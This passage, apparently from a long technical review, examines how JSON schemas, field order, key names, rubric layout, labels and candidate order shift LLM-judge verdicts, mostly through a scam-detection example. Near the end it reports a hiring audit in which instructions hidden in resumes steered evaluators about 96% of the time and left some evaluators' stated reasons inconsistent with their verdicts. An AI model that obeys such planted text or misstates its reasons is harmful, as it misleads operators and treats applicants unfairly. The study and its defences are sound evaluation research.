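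3. The model chooses between them using the record and any hidden reasoning, but no visible reason.
4. It either writes a reason for the verdict it has given or leaves the reason out, since the schema allows both.

The prompt may still contain an instruction to explain first and decide afterwards, but the model can't follow it. The solution is to make both fields required:

```
"required": ["reason", "verdict"]
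```

This problem can't arise with OpenAI, which accepts only schemas in which every field is required. A developer who wants the reason to be optional has to allow the value `null` in that field. The field then keeps its place, but the model can write `null` and give its verdict without first writing a reason.

The tool that creates the schema can also affect the order. Anthropic's Java library builds a schema from a Java class and marks every field as required, even those the developer made optional. The same two fields could therefore appear with the reason first when the schema is built from a Java class, but with the verdict first under the schema above.

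*Let Me Structure Freely?* (Lau, 2025) describes a similar problem at Khan Academy, which uses structured answers in its AI tutor. Its engineers noticed that output quality varied between software frameworks, even with the same model and prompt. They traced this to the order of entries in Python dictionaries and to the way each framework wrote out the schema. Such differences are easy to miss because they appear only in the raw text of the answer.

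The wording of the reason field also matters. Anthropic warns that a field for the model's thinking or step-by-step reasoning may lead to a refusal, and recommends a short explanation instead. A refusal overrides the schema, so the response may contain no verdict, but it has the same status code as a successful response. Judging software that doesn't check for refusals could treat a message as legitimate when the model never judged it.

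## Requiring a structured answer, and naming its keys

A developer who wants a judge's answer as JSON has three separate decisions to make:

- **Request.** The prompt can contain an instruction such as "Reply in JSON with a reason and a verdict". The model can still write anything.
- **Enforcement.** Constrained decoding can block every token that would break the schema.
- **Wording.** The schema needs names for its keys, and it can attach a description to each field. The model may treat these words as instructions.

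Structured-output services often combine all three, so a drop in accuracy could come from any of them. Most recent commercial models lose little or no accuracy when they have to answer in JSON, but smaller open models often lose several percentage points on hard problems. Studies disagree about whether requesting the format or enforcing it lowers accuracy more, but wrong definitions in a schema can lower it more than either.

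### How enforcement can change the winner

At any single step, masking can't change the ranking of the permitted tokens, because it divides all their probabilities by the same number. It can still change which answer wins. Suppose a model would start its answer about the reported message in one of three ways:

| First token | Probability | Final verdict if the model continues freely |
|---|---|---|
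| "The" | 60% | "scam" in 80% of cases, "legitimate" in 20% |
| "legitimate" | 25% | "legitimate" |
| "scam" | 15% | "scam" |

Without a mask, the model answers "scam" with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.15 = 63%. If the mask permits only the two labels, "legitimate" becomes more likely, at 0.25 / 0.40 = 62.5%, because the model can no longer write the sentence that would have led it to "scam". Similarly, the undecided judges studied by Villuri and colleagues nearly always chose the first response when they had to start with a verdict. Small details affect how often this happens, such as the choice of labels. Qwen3-8B would have started with a verdict anyway for 51% of pairs when the labels were X and Y, and for 68% when they were 1 and 2.

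The winner can also change when a label is longer than one token. Suppose the permitted labels are "scam" and "not scam". The model gives "scam" 40% and "not" 60%, but after "not" it gives "sure" 90% and "scam" only 10%. Without the mask, "not scam" therefore has a probability of just 6%. The mask permits "not" because a valid label starts with it, and then leaves "scam" as the only possible next token, so "not scam" wins with 60%.

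Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the general formula. For an answer Y that the schema permits:

P_constrained(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Here Zₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. For "scam" this gives 0.40 / 1 = 0.40, and for "not scam" it gives 0.06 / (1 × 0.10) = 0.60. If the software instead kept the model's original relative probabilities for the two valid labels, "scam" would get 0.40 / 0.46 = 87%. Sampling exactly from that distribution is impractical for long answers, but researchers have developed approximations.

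The masked distribution at each step differs from the original by −log Z, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, where Z is the total probability the model originally gave to the permitted tokens. The difference is zero when Z is 1, because the model would have chosen a permitted token anyway, and 3.3 bits when Z is 0.10.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that enforcement can't make a correct answer less likely, as long as the schema permits that answer and the prompt and reasoning stay the same. This follows from the formula because Z is never greater than 1. In the example, "scam" stays at 40%. But the proof counts "not sure" as a wrong answer, so turning "not sure" into "not scam" doesn't count as a loss. That change would matter to a messaging service that sends unclear cases to a human reviewer.

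### Early evidence

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) began the debate with *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They tested five models using three methods: JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON; a format instruction alone; and a two-step method in which the model answered in ordinary language and then converted its answer. On reasoning tasks such as school maths, stricter formats generally lowered accuracy more. One cause was field order, as in a puzzle about the last letters of words, where GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always put the answer before the reason.

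On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode made Gemini 1.5 Flash much better at choosing among 49 diagnoses and roughly matched or beat free text on the other tests. The researchers suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented errors.

Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% on school maths when the prompt requested JSON in general, but 23% when the prompt also specified the fields. The paper reports parsing errors in 60% of this model's JSON answers on that test, so broken JSON may account for much of the drop. In a later test, GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher with an enforced schema than with a request alone on all three reasoning tasks.

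### The request or the decoder

*The Format Tax* separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it by keeping the prompt the same and turning enforcement on and off. It tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models on mathematics, science and logic problems and on writing longer texts, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. On the three kinds of problems, the open models averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when software also enforced it.

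The researchers then tested 72 combinations of model, task and format, and found a significant loss in 39 of them. In 36 of those 39, the loss was already present with the request alone. Structured answers were usually shorter than free ones, and errors were most common where the length changed most. This suggests that the request led models to cut short or redirect their working.

With the request alone, 24.1% of the answers that had been right in free text became wrong. This overstates the effect of format, because each model answered each question only once, at a temperature of 1, and some answers would have changed on a second run in free text.

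Separating the reasoning from the formatting recovered most of the loss. Answering freely and then reformatting in a second call significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened 2. Hidden reasoning improved 43 and worsened 11. Three of the commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, scored on average the same or slightly higher when asked for a structured format than in free text. But enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation.

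Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about the cause. Three open models solved 200 school maths problems with hidden reasoning off, in five runs each:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

The request helped two of the models and cost the third 3.4 points, while enforcement cost Llama another 25.3.

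The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both tested Qwen3-8B, and enforcement lowered its score by about 1 point in one and 2 in the other. The large drop from enforcement in Verma's results comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which *The Format Tax* did not test. The problems also differed in difficulty. School maths is easy for most of these models, so a request that shortens their working may do little harm there and more on competition problems.

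Whether enforcement appears to help also depends on how a study scores invalid output. *The Format Tax* gave credit for correct answers even when the JSON was broken. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, so a program that discards invalid answers would have gained far more from enforcement than it lost. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer that couldn't be extracted as wrong. They tested open models with matched prompts and formats, and found that enforcement did at least as well as no enforcement.

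How often a model breaks the format may not predict how much enforcement hurts it, although the formula for Z suggests that enforcement hurts only models that would have broken the format. SmolLM3-3B followed the requested format in only 36% of its answers but lost just 1.4 points when software enforced it. Perhaps many of its faults were small, such as a missing bracket, and the mask could correct them without disturbing the reasoning. The cause of Llama's drop is unknown.

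### Large schemas and weaker models

A request for JSON often comes with a long list of required fields, which might itself lower accuracy. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, controlled for this with a prose prompt that asked for the same analysis as the JSON schema, such as the known values, the approach and a check of each step. These are the results on 100 hard mathematics problems, averaged over three runs:

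| Model | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for the same limited capacity, and that strong models have more of it than they need. Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate in free text, but on problems that both solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. Nearly half of Haiku's JSON answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. Raising the limit to 8,192 brought its accuracy back to 84.0%, so most of the drop in accuracy came from running out of tokens. GPT-4o mini never hit the limit, and raising it improved accuracy by almost nothing.

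Sonnet's immunity is less certain than the table suggests. When Fan later retested the same large schema, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%, while its results with free text and smaller schemas stayed the same. Fan attributes the lower scores to a change in the provider's service. Even so, an operator who had tested the schema earlier would have been relying on an outdated result.

Schema size also explains an apparent contradiction about Haiku, which lost nothing in *The Format Tax*, where the schema had just two fields, reasoning and answer, and the limit was 8,192 tokens. In Fan's experiment, Haiku scored 90.3% with a similarly small schema. Removing the reasoning field can be worse than having many fields. GPT-4o fell from 58.7% to 17.0% when the schema had only an answer field. Forcing GPT-4o mini to submit its answer as a function call, which left no visible reasoning, lowered its score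 from 60% to 10%.

Fan did not test constrained decoding with a schema, so these losses come from the request and the interface. The strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What carries over to judging

Nearly all these losses occurred in problem solving, where an answer depends on a series of steps. Choosing between "scam" and "legitimate" usually takes fewer steps. In Fan's experiments, JSON lowered Haiku's score on physics questions by 13 points but raised it by 15 on law questions, where going through the options one by one seemed to help. Applying a rubric may be more like answering the law questions, but a judge that checks a mathematical proof could lose accuracy in the same way as a model that writes one.

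Most direct evidence on judges concerns whether software can read their verdicts. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested how well judges follow a requested format. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put their verdict in double brackets or included a JSON object, but few returned only JSON. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, enforcing the format nearly eliminated unreadable verdicts.

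Enforcement also prevented a less visible error in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The judge scored the coherence of texts from 0 to 100, and the researchers had considered calculating each score from the probabilities of its first token. But the judge wrote its scores one digit at a time, so a score of 85 would have counted as 8. Every text would have failed the coherence threshold without any error message. Constrained decoding returned the full score, though the judge tended to give round numbers.

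Enforcement can also stop a judge from gathering evidence. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that models that call tools with XML-style tags can't write those tags while a JSON grammar is active. A judge with a tool for looking up the sender's other messages would then have to decide without looking them up.

A valid answer may still be wrong. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid tool calls every time in Verma's tests, and enforcing a schema did not make them more accurate. Mistral called a tool in 54% of cases where none was suitable. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) cites a recommendation to report separately how many answers are valid, how many are correct, and how many are valid but wrong. For a judge, the last group includes any scam it labels "legitimate" in valid JSON.

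### Key names as instructions

When a model writes JSON, it generates each value from text that includes the key. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) tested whether a key's name affects the answer. Seven open models were given mathematics problems to solve in JSON, with a reasoning field and an answer field. Le changed only the name of the reasoning field, from `steps` to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps".

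On school maths, the longer key helped five models and harmed two. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, while Llama-3.2-3B fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. In these runs the prompt still described the key as `steps`, so it did not match the enforced schema. When the prompt and the schema both used the longer key, Llama reached 68.5%, its best result. The harm may therefore have come from the mismatch rather than the wording.

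The effects were less consistent on harder problems, where only two models changed significantly, both for the worse. The effects also depended on sampling settings. A distilled DeepSeek model gained 6 points on school maths at temperature 0 but lost 13 at 0.8. A key name that helps in one configuration therefore needs retesting when the configuration changes.

The key names in a judge's structured answer could steer the judge in a similar way, though Le did not study judging. A field named `signs_of_fraud` placed before the verdict prompts the model to list signs of fraud, while one named `reason` does not favor either verdict.

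### Definitions in the schema

Field descriptions offer another place for instructions, and developers sometimes put the definitions of their labels there. Lin compared placements using the 48 workplace messages with made-up labels described earlier. In one condition, the system prompt had the correct definitions but the schema had them attached to the wrong labels. These are the results without hidden reasoning:

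| Model | Definitions in system prompt | Definitions in schema | Correct in prompt, wrong in schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 77.1% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 80.0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 53.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8% | 82.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 made less use of definitions in the schema, and wrong definitions there barely affected them. Both gained more from the reasoning field that Lin added before the label than from moving the definitions to the system prompt. GPT-5.5 scored perfectly with the definitions in either place, so an ordinary test would not have revealed that conflicting definitions could lower its score by 27 points. Hidden reasoning reduced that drop only slightly. Haiku scored 7.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often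 have followed the wrong definitions.

Because this is a classification task, it is the closest of these experiments to judging. The conflict was extreme, but a milder one could easily arise if an operator revises the rubric in the prompt and leaves an old definition in the schema.

### Less varied answers

Format can also affect how models answer questions with no single correct answer. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave 44 models 31 prompts such as "Name a tree" and measured how unusual each answer was compared with the other models' answers. This measure, surprisal, is roughly −log₂ q, where q is the share of the other models' answers that match.

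Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in ordinary chat to 1.58 when the prompt requested JSON. An answer with 1.80 bits makes up about 29% of the other models' answers, and an answer with 1.58 bits makes up about 33%. When the prompt was "Pick a word", the share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%. XML had a similar overall effect to JSON. YAML and CSV had no significant effect, and putting the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Enforcing the JSON schema lowered surprisal by only another 0.03 bits, so nearly all of JSON's effect came from the request.

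A format that pushes different models towards the same answer could make their errors overlap more, which would matter for a panel of judges that decides by majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, but if they always make the same errors, it is right only 80% of the time. More overlap would also make a unanimous verdict weaker evidence than it seems.

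Parikh says LLM judges may be affected, but expects no harm where there is one correct value, as in classification. The experiment did not test whether judges make more of the same errors when they answer in JSON. The risk is probably greater for open-ended judgments, such as naming an essay's main weakness, than for a choice between "scam" and "legitimate".

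## The layout of the judge's prompt: rubrics, labels and candidates

Besides the record, a judge's prompt contains instructions, a rubric, labels for the possible verdicts, and sometimes a reference answer, which is an example with a known score. A prompt for the reported message might look like this:

```
Rate how likely it is that the reported message is a scam.

Score 1: no sign of a scam
Score 2: one weak sign
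Score 3: several weak signs
Score 4: one strong sign
Score 5: several strong signs

Example with score 5: "Your parcel is on hold. Pay the 2 euro fee here."

Report: {"message": "Hi, it's Anna. New number! Can you call me?", ...}
```

Listing score 5 first or labeling the scores A to E doesn't change what any score means, but in experiments such changes alter between a sixth and a half of a judge's scores, mostly by one point. When a judge has to choose between two candidates, swapping their order can change even more verdicts. There is much less evidence on whether the instructions should come before or after the material being judged.

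### Choosing a score from a list

A judge that scores a single message could still show position bias, because it has to pick one of five descriptions from a list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that this makes scoring an implicit multiple-choice question, and that judges favour certain positions in the list.

The bias is hard to see in an ordinary rubric, because the last option is also the highest score. A judge that often picks it may simply be generous. Xu and colleagues separated the two with balanced permutation, which presents the same response under ten orders of the rubric:

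```
1 2 3 4 5      5 4 3 2 1
2 3 4 5 1      4 3 2 1 5
3 4 5 1 2      3 2 1 5 4
4 5 1 2 3      2 1 5 4 3
5 1 2 3 4      1 5 4 3 2
```

Across the ten orders, each score appears in each position twice. A judge that gives a response a 4 under every order therefore picks each position 20% of the time, and so does a judge that gives every response a 5. A consistent departure from 20% means position affected the choice.

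The researchers tested six open models on chatbot answers, stories and news summaries. These are the results for SummEval, a set of summaries that experts had rated:

| Judge | Picked the first option | Picked the last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
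| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 11 percentage points more often than it would have without a bias, so position must have decided at least 11% of its choices. GPT-OSS-20B picked the last option less often than it would have without a bias, and the larger GPT-OSS model showed almost no bias. Therefore, no single order of the rubric would suit all six judges.

Having the judges write feedback before giving their score did not remove this bias, and neither did changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning. Writing the rubric as prose made the bias 21% stronger on average, and telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale helped most, weakening the bias by about a third.

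For most judges, the bias was weakest with three or five possible scores and stronger with two or nine. Asking a judge to choose between "scam" and "legitimate" therefore doesn't protect against it.

Xu and colleagues also ranked four responses to each prompt twice, once by their scores under the usual rubric order and once by their average scores across all ten orders. The top response changed for 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, it changed for 21–38%. Ties may account for some of these changes. With one order and a temperature of zero, a judge gives nearly the same whole number every time, so two responses can easily tie for first. Averaging over ten orders can separate them by a fraction of a point.

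### Several criteria in one prompt

Operators often save money by having a judge score several criteria at once. For the reported message, these might be urgency, impersonation and requests for money. Xu and colleagues rotated the order of six criteria for stories and four for summaries, keeping each scale the same. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's score depended significantly on its place in the list.

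Moving one criterion had the largest effect for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries, where it changed that criterion's average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Across the judges and datasets, the average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points. Adding a new criterion at the top of a prompt could therefore shift the scores for all the old ones.

The experiment does not show whether the order in the prompt or the order in the answer caused this. The judges had to write their scores in the same order as the criteria, so moving a criterion also changed which scores a judge had written before scoring it. For example, a low score for urgency might lead a judge to give a lower score for impersonation.

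### Reversing the scale

The numbers themselves can also influence a judge. A scale on which 5 means "excellent" carries the same information as one on which 1 means "excellent", provided that the rubric explains it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested seven judges on five benchmarks with both versions. They converted the reversed scores back to the normal scale:

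converted score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score

On a five-point scale, a reversed score of 2 becomes 6 − 2 = 4. The researchers also ran the normal version twice to find out how often each judge agreed with itself. The cost of reversal is

Δ = (agreement between two normal runs) − (agreement between a normal and a reversed run)

This correction changes which judges look robust. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score after reversal in 80.8% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 81.9%. When nothing changed, Gemma repeated its score 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 86.2%. Reversal therefore lowered agreement by 17 percentage points for Gemma and only 4 for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o mini had the largest drop, at 25 points.

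Reversal lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, by more than 2 points in 30 of them. A Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters lost more agreement than one with 27 billion on four of the five benchmarks, so larger models were not necessarily less affected.

GPT-4o mini was fairly consistent on both the normal and the reversed scale, but its judgments differed between the two. Kim and colleagues ran it twice on each scale to check whether the reversed one, being unusual, simply made its scores erratic. The two normal runs agreed in 90.2% of cases and the two reversed runs in 86.6%, but a normal and a reversed run agreed in only 65.0%.

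The researchers kept the numbers and swapped the descriptions attached to them. In a rubric that lists the scores in order, this also moves "excellent" from one end of the list to the other, so some of the loss could come from the position bias that Xu and colleagues measured rather than from the numbers.

For six of the seven judges, reversal did the least harm to judgments of consistency, which measures whether the source article supports the summary. It did the most harm to judgments of coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge is steadier when it can check its answer against a text. If so, "the account has earlier reports" would be a more robust criterion than "the message feels suspicious". But on another benchmark, safety was among the criteria that suffered most even though its rubrics were fairly explicit, so this explanation is incomplete.

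Reversing the direction of the scale can also change which system a judge ranks first. This happened with two of the seven judges on BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark with a separate rubric for each task.

### Labels and reference answers

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) compared several such changes in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their baseline prompt listed the scores from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer. They changed one of three things at a time:

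- **Rubric order.** They listed the scores from 5 to 1 or in random order.
- **Labels.** They replaced the numbers with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v.
- **Reference answer.** They added an example answer with a score attached.

The researchers measured the flip rate and the average size of the change in points. They also measured how well the scores correlated with human ratings, or with GPT-4.1's scores where human ratings were missing, and how often a judge used each score. These are the flip rates on the 2,780 responses in BiGGen-Bench:

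| Judge | 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference with score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |

Most of the score changes were small. When the descending order changed GPT-4o's score, the average shift was 1.2 points. That may not matter for an average over thousands of responses, but it does matter if a service blocks every message that scores 4 or more.

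Some of these flips are random. Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero but did not measure how often a judge changed its score on an identical prompt. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, also at temperature zero, changed about 6–13% of its scores on a five-point scale when the prompt was identical, depending on the benchmark.

Li and colleagues recommend trying a rubric in descending order and labels that are letters or Roman numerals, because the conventional layout was often not the most accurate. The evidence for this recommendation is weak. With the descending order, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings on BiGGen-Bench rose from 0.567 to 0.584, and Mistral's rose from 0.507 to 0.538. Roman numerals helped GPT-4o in most tests but generally made DeepSeek and both Qwen models less accurate. The researchers advise against a random order because they say it confuses the judge,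 but GPT-4o did better with a random order than with the usual one on both datasets with human ratings. An operator would have to test these layouts on their own judge.

The advice on reference answers has better support. A reference with the top score gave some of the most accurate results on both datasets where the researchers tried it. A good example adds information and should change some scores, so its high flip rate is not a sign of unreliability. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, however, three of the judges tended to give new responses a score close to it. A messaging service that adds one borderline scam as an example could therefore end up with too many borderline scores.

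Category order also matters for classification. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, a post by the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that some models changed their classification of an ambiguous item nearly every time the prompt template or category order changed. Telling a model to avoid bias sometimes made it more biased. In one setup that had been fairly balanced, the instruction reduced the share of "A" answers to 26.6%.

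### Two candidates in either order

Position bias is easiest to see when a judge compares two candidates. Suppose a moderator has time for only one report, and a judge has to pick the more suspicious of two, one about Anna and one about Boris. The operator runs the comparison twice, with the reports in both orders:

| Anna's report first | Boris's report first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| picks the first | picks the second | Anna both times |
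| picks the second | picks the first | Boris both times |
| picks the first | picks the first | depends on position |
| picks the second | picks the second | depends on position |

Studies summarise such results in two ways that are easy to confuse. Let a be the share of pairs where the judge picks the first position both times, and b the share where it picks the second position both times. If there are no ties, then

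flip rate = a + b

share of first-position picks = 50% + (a − b) / 2

If a judge picks whichever candidate comes first in 30% of pairs and whichever comes second in another 30%, it picks each position half the time and seems unbiased, but 60% of its verdicts depend on the order.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested whether the order of candidates affects hiring judgments. They started with 14 resumes that met all the requirements of a job, then made weaker versions by removing required qualifications and stronger ones by adding preferred qualifications. This gave 210 resumes with a known intended ranking. All four evaluators picked the stronger resume more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

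When the stronger resume came first, those two models picked it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win, which doesn't quite follow because the evaluators could also declare a tie. Still, the stronger candidate clearly lost much of its advantage. When the evaluators had to choose from four resumes, the strongest was most likely to win when listed last, and its chances fell the closer it was to the top.

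Other judges favour the first position. In a benchmark that @LechMazur (2026) announced in April, models compared two lightly edited versions of the same story. When the order was swapped, the median model changed its choice in 45% of the pairs where it made a clear choice, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. On average, the models picked the version shown first 63% of the time. A judge with a 45% flip rate and a 63% first-pick rate would choose the first position in both orders for 35.5% of pairs and the second in both orders for 9.5%.

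These flip rates are high partly because the two versions were so similar. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma et al., 2024) tested 15 judges on 22 tasks and found that position bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the candidates. The bias has the most influence on close decisions, and order should rarely matter when one message is an obvious scam and the other an ordinary greeting.

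Length can make a comparison harder too. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o mini flipped its verdict in 78.7% of comparisons on one set of long texts, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

The same model can favour opposite positions in different tasks. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o mini compared pairs of news summaries. It always picked the summary in second position for 273 pairs and the one in first position for 27. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model compared answers to 29 questions and favoured the first answer on 21 of them. An operator therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and apply the same correction to every other task.

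Candidate quality may be one reason. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models comparing resumes favoured the first option when all the options were good and later ones when the options were worse. But the evaluators in the hiring audit favoured the last resume even when every resume met all the requirements, so quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Newer and larger models are often less biased, with clear exceptions. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the share of first-position picks was from 50% on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3-8B, and was generally smaller for reasoning models and the most capable models. *FiRE* (2026) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were more consistent when comparing translations. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly recent model,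 had the strongest bias of the three judges in *BayesJudge*. It always picked the second summary for 794 pairs and always picked the first for one pair.

The two measures can also give opposite impressions of the same model. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on chatbot answers that contained advertising, and only GPT-5.4 showed no clear overall preference for either version. GPT-5.4 also had the highest flip rate in the story benchmark. The tasks differ, but in either one a judge could flip often without having an overall preference.

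Scoring each candidate separately avoids the problem of candidate order, but the choice of scale then matters more. In the hiring audit, scores from 0 to 100 reflected changes in qualifications better than a choice between "shortlist" and "reject". For a software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the original resume an average score of 72.0, the version without three required qualifications 59.5, and the version with three extra qualifications 81.2. When it had to choose between the two labels, it shortlisted all three versions every time.

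The scores were not interchangeable between models. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73. A company that switched models but kept its cutoff could accept many more or far fewer applicants.

### Wording compared with order

Two templates can also differ in wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured the effect of wording with *JudgeSense*, a benchmark of 880 items from datasets with human labels. One pair of instructions is "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both of which require a yes or no. Each of 25 judges got every item under two wordings, and also an identical prompt a second time.

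The cost of rewording is the drop in agreement compared with an identical repeat:

cost = (agreement between two identical prompts) − (agreement between two wordings)

| Task | Average cost of rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

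These averages leave out judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on a task. Such a judge's agreement has little room to fall, so the drop can look small even if the judge is unreliable.

Coherence ratings were affected most, largely because a five-point scale leaves more room for disagreement. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as "high" and everything else as "low", the effect shrank to 7.4 points. A service that only decides whether to block a message would therefore see fewer changes in its decisions than in its scores.

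*JudgeSense* did not measure the effect of order, but its results overlap with those of two other studies. Gemma-4-31B rated SummEval summaries in both *JudgeSense* and the scale-reversal experiment. Rewording the prompt lowered its agreement by 11 points, and reversing the scale lowered it by 17. The comparison is approximate because the scale experiment included two criteria besides coherence.

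*JudgeSense* and *Reliability without Validity* both tested Qwen3-8B on answers from MT-Bench, which allows a comparison between the effects of wording and candidate order. Rewording changed 23% of the model's choices, and an identical repeat changed 17%. Its first-position share was 19.2 points away from 50%. By the formula above, swapping the answers therefore changed at least 38% of its choices, if there were no ties. *JudgeSense* used only pairs where people clearly preferred one answer, which makes flips less likely. Still, both comparisons suggest that order can matter more than wording.

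An earlier version of *JudgeSense* always put the correct candidate first, so a judge that answered "A" every time got a perfect score. Most judges gave the same letter throughout, which also made them appear completely unaffected by changes in wording. The researchers withdrew that version, and the new one presents every pair in both orders.

The software that runs a judge can also affect its consistency. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent it fifty items at a time, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The program also gave no control over temperature, so batching may not be the only cause. Still, an operator who tests a judge on single messages can't assume the results apply to batches.

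### Instructions before or after the material

Researchers do not agree on where to put the rubric. Li and colleagues put the reference answer and the rubric before the response, while Xu and colleagues put both after it when they scored a single criterion. The two groups adapted their prompts from the same family of templates, but neither tested the effect of moving these parts. Some pairs of instructions in *JudgeSense* also put the material in different places. The query starts 9% of the way through one template for relevance and 46% through another. The wording also changes, so the effect of placement remains unknown.

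The closest evidence comes from Ok and Lee's reading-comprehension tests, where small models did better when the passage came before the question and options, though the advantage was smaller with short passages or step-by-step reasoning. If a rubric works like a list of options, a judge might do better with the report before the rubric. But the operator would then lose the discount for reusing the rubric's stored states.

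Separating instructions from the material being judged may matter more than their order when someone else writes the material. Roy and colleagues hid requests in resumes, such as one to shortlist the candidate. They then added rules to the prompt about who could change a decision, and marked outside text by replacing its spaces with a special character. These controls reduced the success rate of the hidden requests from about 96% to below 6%. Because the design combined rules with marking, the figure does not measure the effect of formatting alone.

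Such an attempt might not show in the final verdict. In the hiring audit, some hidden requests left the decision unchanged but made the evaluator's stated reasons inconsistent with its assessment of the candidate.

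## Safety classifiers and monitors

A safety classifier usually comes with a fixed prompt template, so its operator makes fewer formatting choices than the operator of a general-purpose judge. The classifier's verdicts can still change with the style of the answer it checks, or when harmless documents appear next to the text. But in a 2026 benchmark of monitors, changing how the same transcripts were divided into turns hardly affected how well two classifiers separated harmful transcripts from harmless ones.

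### How a classifier is prompted

A classifier's prompt typically contains an instruction, a list of policy categories, the conversation and a request for a one-word verdict. For the reported message, it might look like this:

```
Check whether the message below breaks our policy.

Categories:
1. Fraud
2. Threats of violence
3. Private information about other people

Message: "Hi, it's Anna. New number! Can you call me?"

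Answer "safe" or "unsafe".
```

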